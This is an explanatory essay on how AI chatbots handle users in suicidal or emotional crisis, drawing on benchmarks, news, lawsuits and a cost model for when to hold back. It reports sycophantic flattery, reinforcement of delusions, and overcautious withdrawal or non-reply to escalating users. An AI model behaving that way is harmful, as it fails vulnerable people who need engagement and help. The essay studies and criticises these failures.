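Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI developers, has studied fewer but longer conversations. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers tried to make one small Gemini model fail. The testers found at least one violation in 18 of them. The most common was sycophantic engagement, in 15 conversations, followed by emotional dependency and reinforcement of psychosis, in 10 each. The results show that the model could fail under sustained pressure, but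 not when its safeguards first failed, because the testers labelled whole conversations.

### DistressBench and the 35% figure

The main part of DistressBench tests how models respond to people in a suicidal or self-harm crisis. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 short conversations. For each one, a model drafted a list of things a good reply should do, and the clinicians revised it heavily. Rein and colleagues tested 25 models.

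When a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one of the clinicians' criteria for resources 35.3% of the time. TIME's *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) summarised the research as showing that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources". That wording could easily lead a reader to conclude that models offered no referral in a third of conversations, which would be a more serious failure than the researchers found.

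They examined 200 of the conversations behind the 35.3% figure. The model offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them and none in the other 5.5%. In 77% of the sample, it named a crisis line or emergency service. If that sample is typical, models gave no route to help in about 2% of the conversations where they had recognised a crisis (0.353 × 0.055 = 0.019). More often, the model gave generic advice or left out a step the clinicians wanted, such as a particular service.

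The scoring also raises a concern about over-containment. It counted only the last reply, so a model that had already given a crisis line had to mention help again. In 21% of the multi-turn conversations that Rein and colleagues examined, a route to help appeared earlier but not in the last reply. That omission is sometimes dangerous, but a model that repeats the same crisis number in every reply may sound as if it has stopped listening.

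The results for steadying people matter more for pacing.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give usable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |

The table omits safety disclaimers, which most models rarely gave. Several models met more than 85% of the criteria for compassion but fewer than half of those for de-escalation. A model can therefore be kind to a frightened person without helping them calm down.

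A high score may not mean that a reply would help, though. Longer replies scored better, and the top model's replies had a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model. Adjusting for length moved the top model from first place to seventh. People have told researchers that they struggle to take in long replies when anxious, so someone in crisis might get less from a 747-word reply than its score suggests.

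### GPT-4o, a death and the lawsuits

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too agreeable. The company acknowledged that the model not only flattered users but could also fuel anger or reinforce other negative emotions. The episode is evidence that a developer can release an overly agreeable model before noticing the problem, but it doesn't show how many users were harmed.

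A person can confide in a chatbot while hiding suicidal thoughts from everyone else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the case of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, best friend and therapist had not known she was suicidal. Months later, her friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it.

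Her mother believes the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. That is possible, but nobody can know what she would have done without it. The log does show that a model can recommend a crisis line and still leave a suicidal person alone with software. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that people who intend to die need a connection to a trained human.

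Rottenberg's parents chose not to sue. Other families have sued AI companies, alleging that chatbots led their relatives to suicide or supported them in it. According to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*, OpenAI and Google deny the allegations against them. The lawsuits may make chat logs and company documents public, but their claims are still unproven. The lawsuits also can't establish how often such deaths happen or how many people a chatbot has helped to stay alive.

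### When holding back does harm

Some users have complained that a hotline message or an unprompted "take a breath" felt dismissive. A crisis line makes sense for someone who may be in danger, but the man on the step has said only that a memory is keeping him awake. If he gets a phone number, he may conclude that the memory is too much for the model and not mention it again. These complaints are anecdotal, and nobody appears to have measured how many people stop talking after such a message.

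However, *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) measured a model withdrawing. In the study, 43 American therapists and trainees played fictional clients in conversation with OLMo-2-32b, an open model. Each client disclosed seven risk factors for suicide, one per message, including hopelessness and a previous attempt. The order varied between clients, so the researchers could separate the effect of each risk factor from the effect of how many had come before it.

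In the 829 replies the therapists rated, the model became less likely to invite the client to keep talking as risk factors accumulated, and it often failed to name the risk the client had just described. Judd and colleagues warn that users could experience this as dismissal or abandonment and become less willing to seek help. The experiment tested one 2025 model and five orders of disclosure, with no real clients, so it shows that the model withdrew but not how this affects disclosure.

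*Between Help and Harm* (2025) tested five models on mental health crises and found that they relied on formulaic, inauthentic default replies and handled indirect signs of risk poorly. One model in DistressBench gave no reply in 7.5% of conversations overall, including 34.2% of those where the user's distress was escalating but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that counts refusals as safe would give a filter like this a perfect score, even though it leaves agitated users without a reply.

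Services staffed by people also provide indirect evidence. Morrin and colleagues point out that ending psychotherapy early is associated with worse results, and that people who call crisis lines often improve during the call, so a sudden disconnection can interrupt their recovery. They compare a chatbot's abrupt refusal to a therapist walking out of the room. The comparison is fair as a warning, but patients who leave therapy early may differ from those who stay, and losing a chatbot may hurt less than losing a therapist.

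Too much soothing can cause a different harm. An earlier version of *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026), the audit of 810 conversations, gives the example of someone with OCD who keeps checking and avoiding things because the chatbot keeps reassuring them about contamination. Yet the audit's simulated users with OCD generally received less concerning replies than the other simulated users. One of the journal's reviewers also noted that most friends would offer reassurance, so it is debatable how much better a general chatbot should have to do.

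### Referring someone and continuing to talk

A model can give a suicidal user a crisis line and continue the conversation in the same reply. Judd and colleagues treat naming a specific service and inviting further discussion as two separate parts of an adequate response, and a therapist would expect to do both. For example, a model could write:

> I'm glad you told me. Are you thinking about killing yourself tonight? If you might act on it, please call emergency services or a crisis line now. You can keep writing to me while you do. Is there anyone nearby who could sit with you?

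The reply asks directly about suicide. Judd and colleagues cite research in clinical settings in which asking did not cause suicidal thoughts, as some people fear, and may have reduced them. They also cite a review of nearly 50 years of prevention studies, in which treatments that addressed suicide explicitly worked better than those that avoided it.

The model can keep talking with the person, ask about safety and help them reach someone without going deeper by proposing a theory about why they feel hopeless. It should also keep encouraging human contact, because a person who feels that the conversation is enough might delay calling someone.

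### What developers have changed

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* lists several changes made to ChatGPT in 2025, including wider access to crisis hotlines, reminders to take breaks during long sessions, and a system that moves sensitive conversations to safer models. The company said it wanted ChatGPT to remain a supportive place for people to process their feelings, while guiding them to friends, family or professionals when appropriate. This goal is compatible with pacing, but it doesn't specify how deep the processing may go.

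The problem gets attention because it affects so many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users each week have a conversation that includes explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than a billion, so the same rate would now mean at least 1.5 million people a week.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update, which achieved a 65–80% reduction in replies that fell short of its desired behaviour. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* reports that experts also compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found undesired replies 52% less common for suicide and self-harm and 42% less common for emotional reliance. These figures measure what the model wrote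 against OpenAI's definition of a good reply, and a reply could meet that definition but still seem cold or formulaic to a user.

In December 2025, Anthropic published results from its own multi-turn tests of conversations about suicide and self-harm. Morrin and colleagues note that the company reported only overall figures, so outsiders couldn't see whether Claude's replies got worse as conversations continued.

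An independent evaluation suggests that newer models are safer in obvious crises. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models dating from May 2024 to July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real conversations, which made the simulated users more realistic. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and directed people to human support more often than older models did. The newest ones reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

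The remaining failures tend to occur when a user presents the danger as a task. For instance, recent models might help with creative writing about suicide when the details suggest that the user is writing about themselves. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports a similar result from Mpathic, a company that tests chatbots. Models handled explicit suicide risk better than unclear cases and missed subtle signs of eating disorders. A developer could make models more suspicious, but then more people writing an ordinary sad story would receive a crisis message.

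OpenAI has paid some attention to that risk in more recent work. In September 2026 it introduced MentalHealthBench, with help from more than 80 licensed experts, because most earlier tests had concentrated on emergencies. The new benchmark also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships, and OpenAI says such conversations require respect for people's agency. Unlike a test limited to suicidal users, a test of this kind could penalise a model for being too cautious with the man on the step.

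### Comparing the two costs

Developers have to decide how many over-cautious replies to accept in order to prevent a dangerous one. Let *p* be the chance that a user is too overwhelmed to go deeper. A simple rule is to hold back when:

p × cost of going too deep > (1 − p) × cost of holding back

The left side is the expected harm of going deeper, which hurts the user only if they are overwhelmed. The right side is the expected harm of holding back from someone who was ready. Rearranging the rule shows how much worse the first mistake must be to justify holding back:

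cost of going too deep / cost of holding back > (1 − p) / p

In the invented example of a fairly good arousal detector, 28% of the users it flagged were overwhelmed. Holding back with these users is justified only if going too deep is at least 0.72 / 0.28 = 2.6 times as harmful as holding back unnecessarily. Only 4% of the users it did not flag were overwhelmed, so for them going too deep would have to be at least 24 times as harmful. On a crisis service where 60% of flagged users were overwhelmed, the ratio for flagged users falls to 0.67, so the model should hold back with them even if the two mistakes are equally harmful.

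Nobody has measured either harm. Tests with simulated users measure only what models write. News reports and lawsuits describe what happened to particular people, but they can't show how common the harm is and often can't show what caused it. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 119 papers that catalogued 22 types of harm from mental health chatbots. The review found that the frequency of problems such as sycophancy, and their effect on users, remain unclear. The harm from over-containment is even harder to measure, because a person who gives up on a conversation leaves no record of how it might have helped them.

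The rule can still show how the answer depends on the situation. Suppose there are two users, with invented numbers for the harms and *p* set to 0.28 for both so that only the harms differ. The first is upset after a quarrel with her sister. Going too deep would spoil her evening, a harm of 2, and holding back would leave her feeling brushed off, a harm of 1. The second is suicidal. Going too deep could contribute to a death, a harm of 100. Holding back, which here means steadying him, asking about his safety, giving him a crisis line and continuing to talk, carries a harm of 2.

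The model could also ask first. Suppose the question itself does 0.1 units of harm. Suppose also that 40% of overwhelmed users say they are fine, so the model goes deeper, and that 10% of users who are ready decline and miss something useful.

| Choice | Expected cost after the quarrel | Expected cost for the suicidal user |
|---|---|---|
| Go deeper | 0.56 | 28 |
| Hold back | 0.72 | 1.4 |
| Ask first | 0.40 | 11.4 |

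After the quarrel, going deeper is slightly better than holding back, because the ratio of the harms is 2 and the rule requires 2.6 to justify holding back. Asking first is better than either, because most people answer correctly and a wrong answer does little harm. The same reasoning probably applies to the man on the step, as long as he shows no sign of danger.

For the suicidal user, holding back is clearly best. Asking whether he wants to go deeper is much safer than going ahead, but it still relies on his answer when a mistake could be fatal. The model should instead ask whether he is safe, and leave any interpretation of his despair for later.

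The result also depends on what holding back involves. If the model gave the suicidal user a phone number and then ended the conversation, the harm to someone who was ready to talk might be 50 instead of 2. The expected harm would rise to 36, which is worse than the 28 for going deeper. Even 36 is too low, because it includes no harm from holding back with an overwhelmed person, who could be badly hurt if the conversation suddenly stopped.
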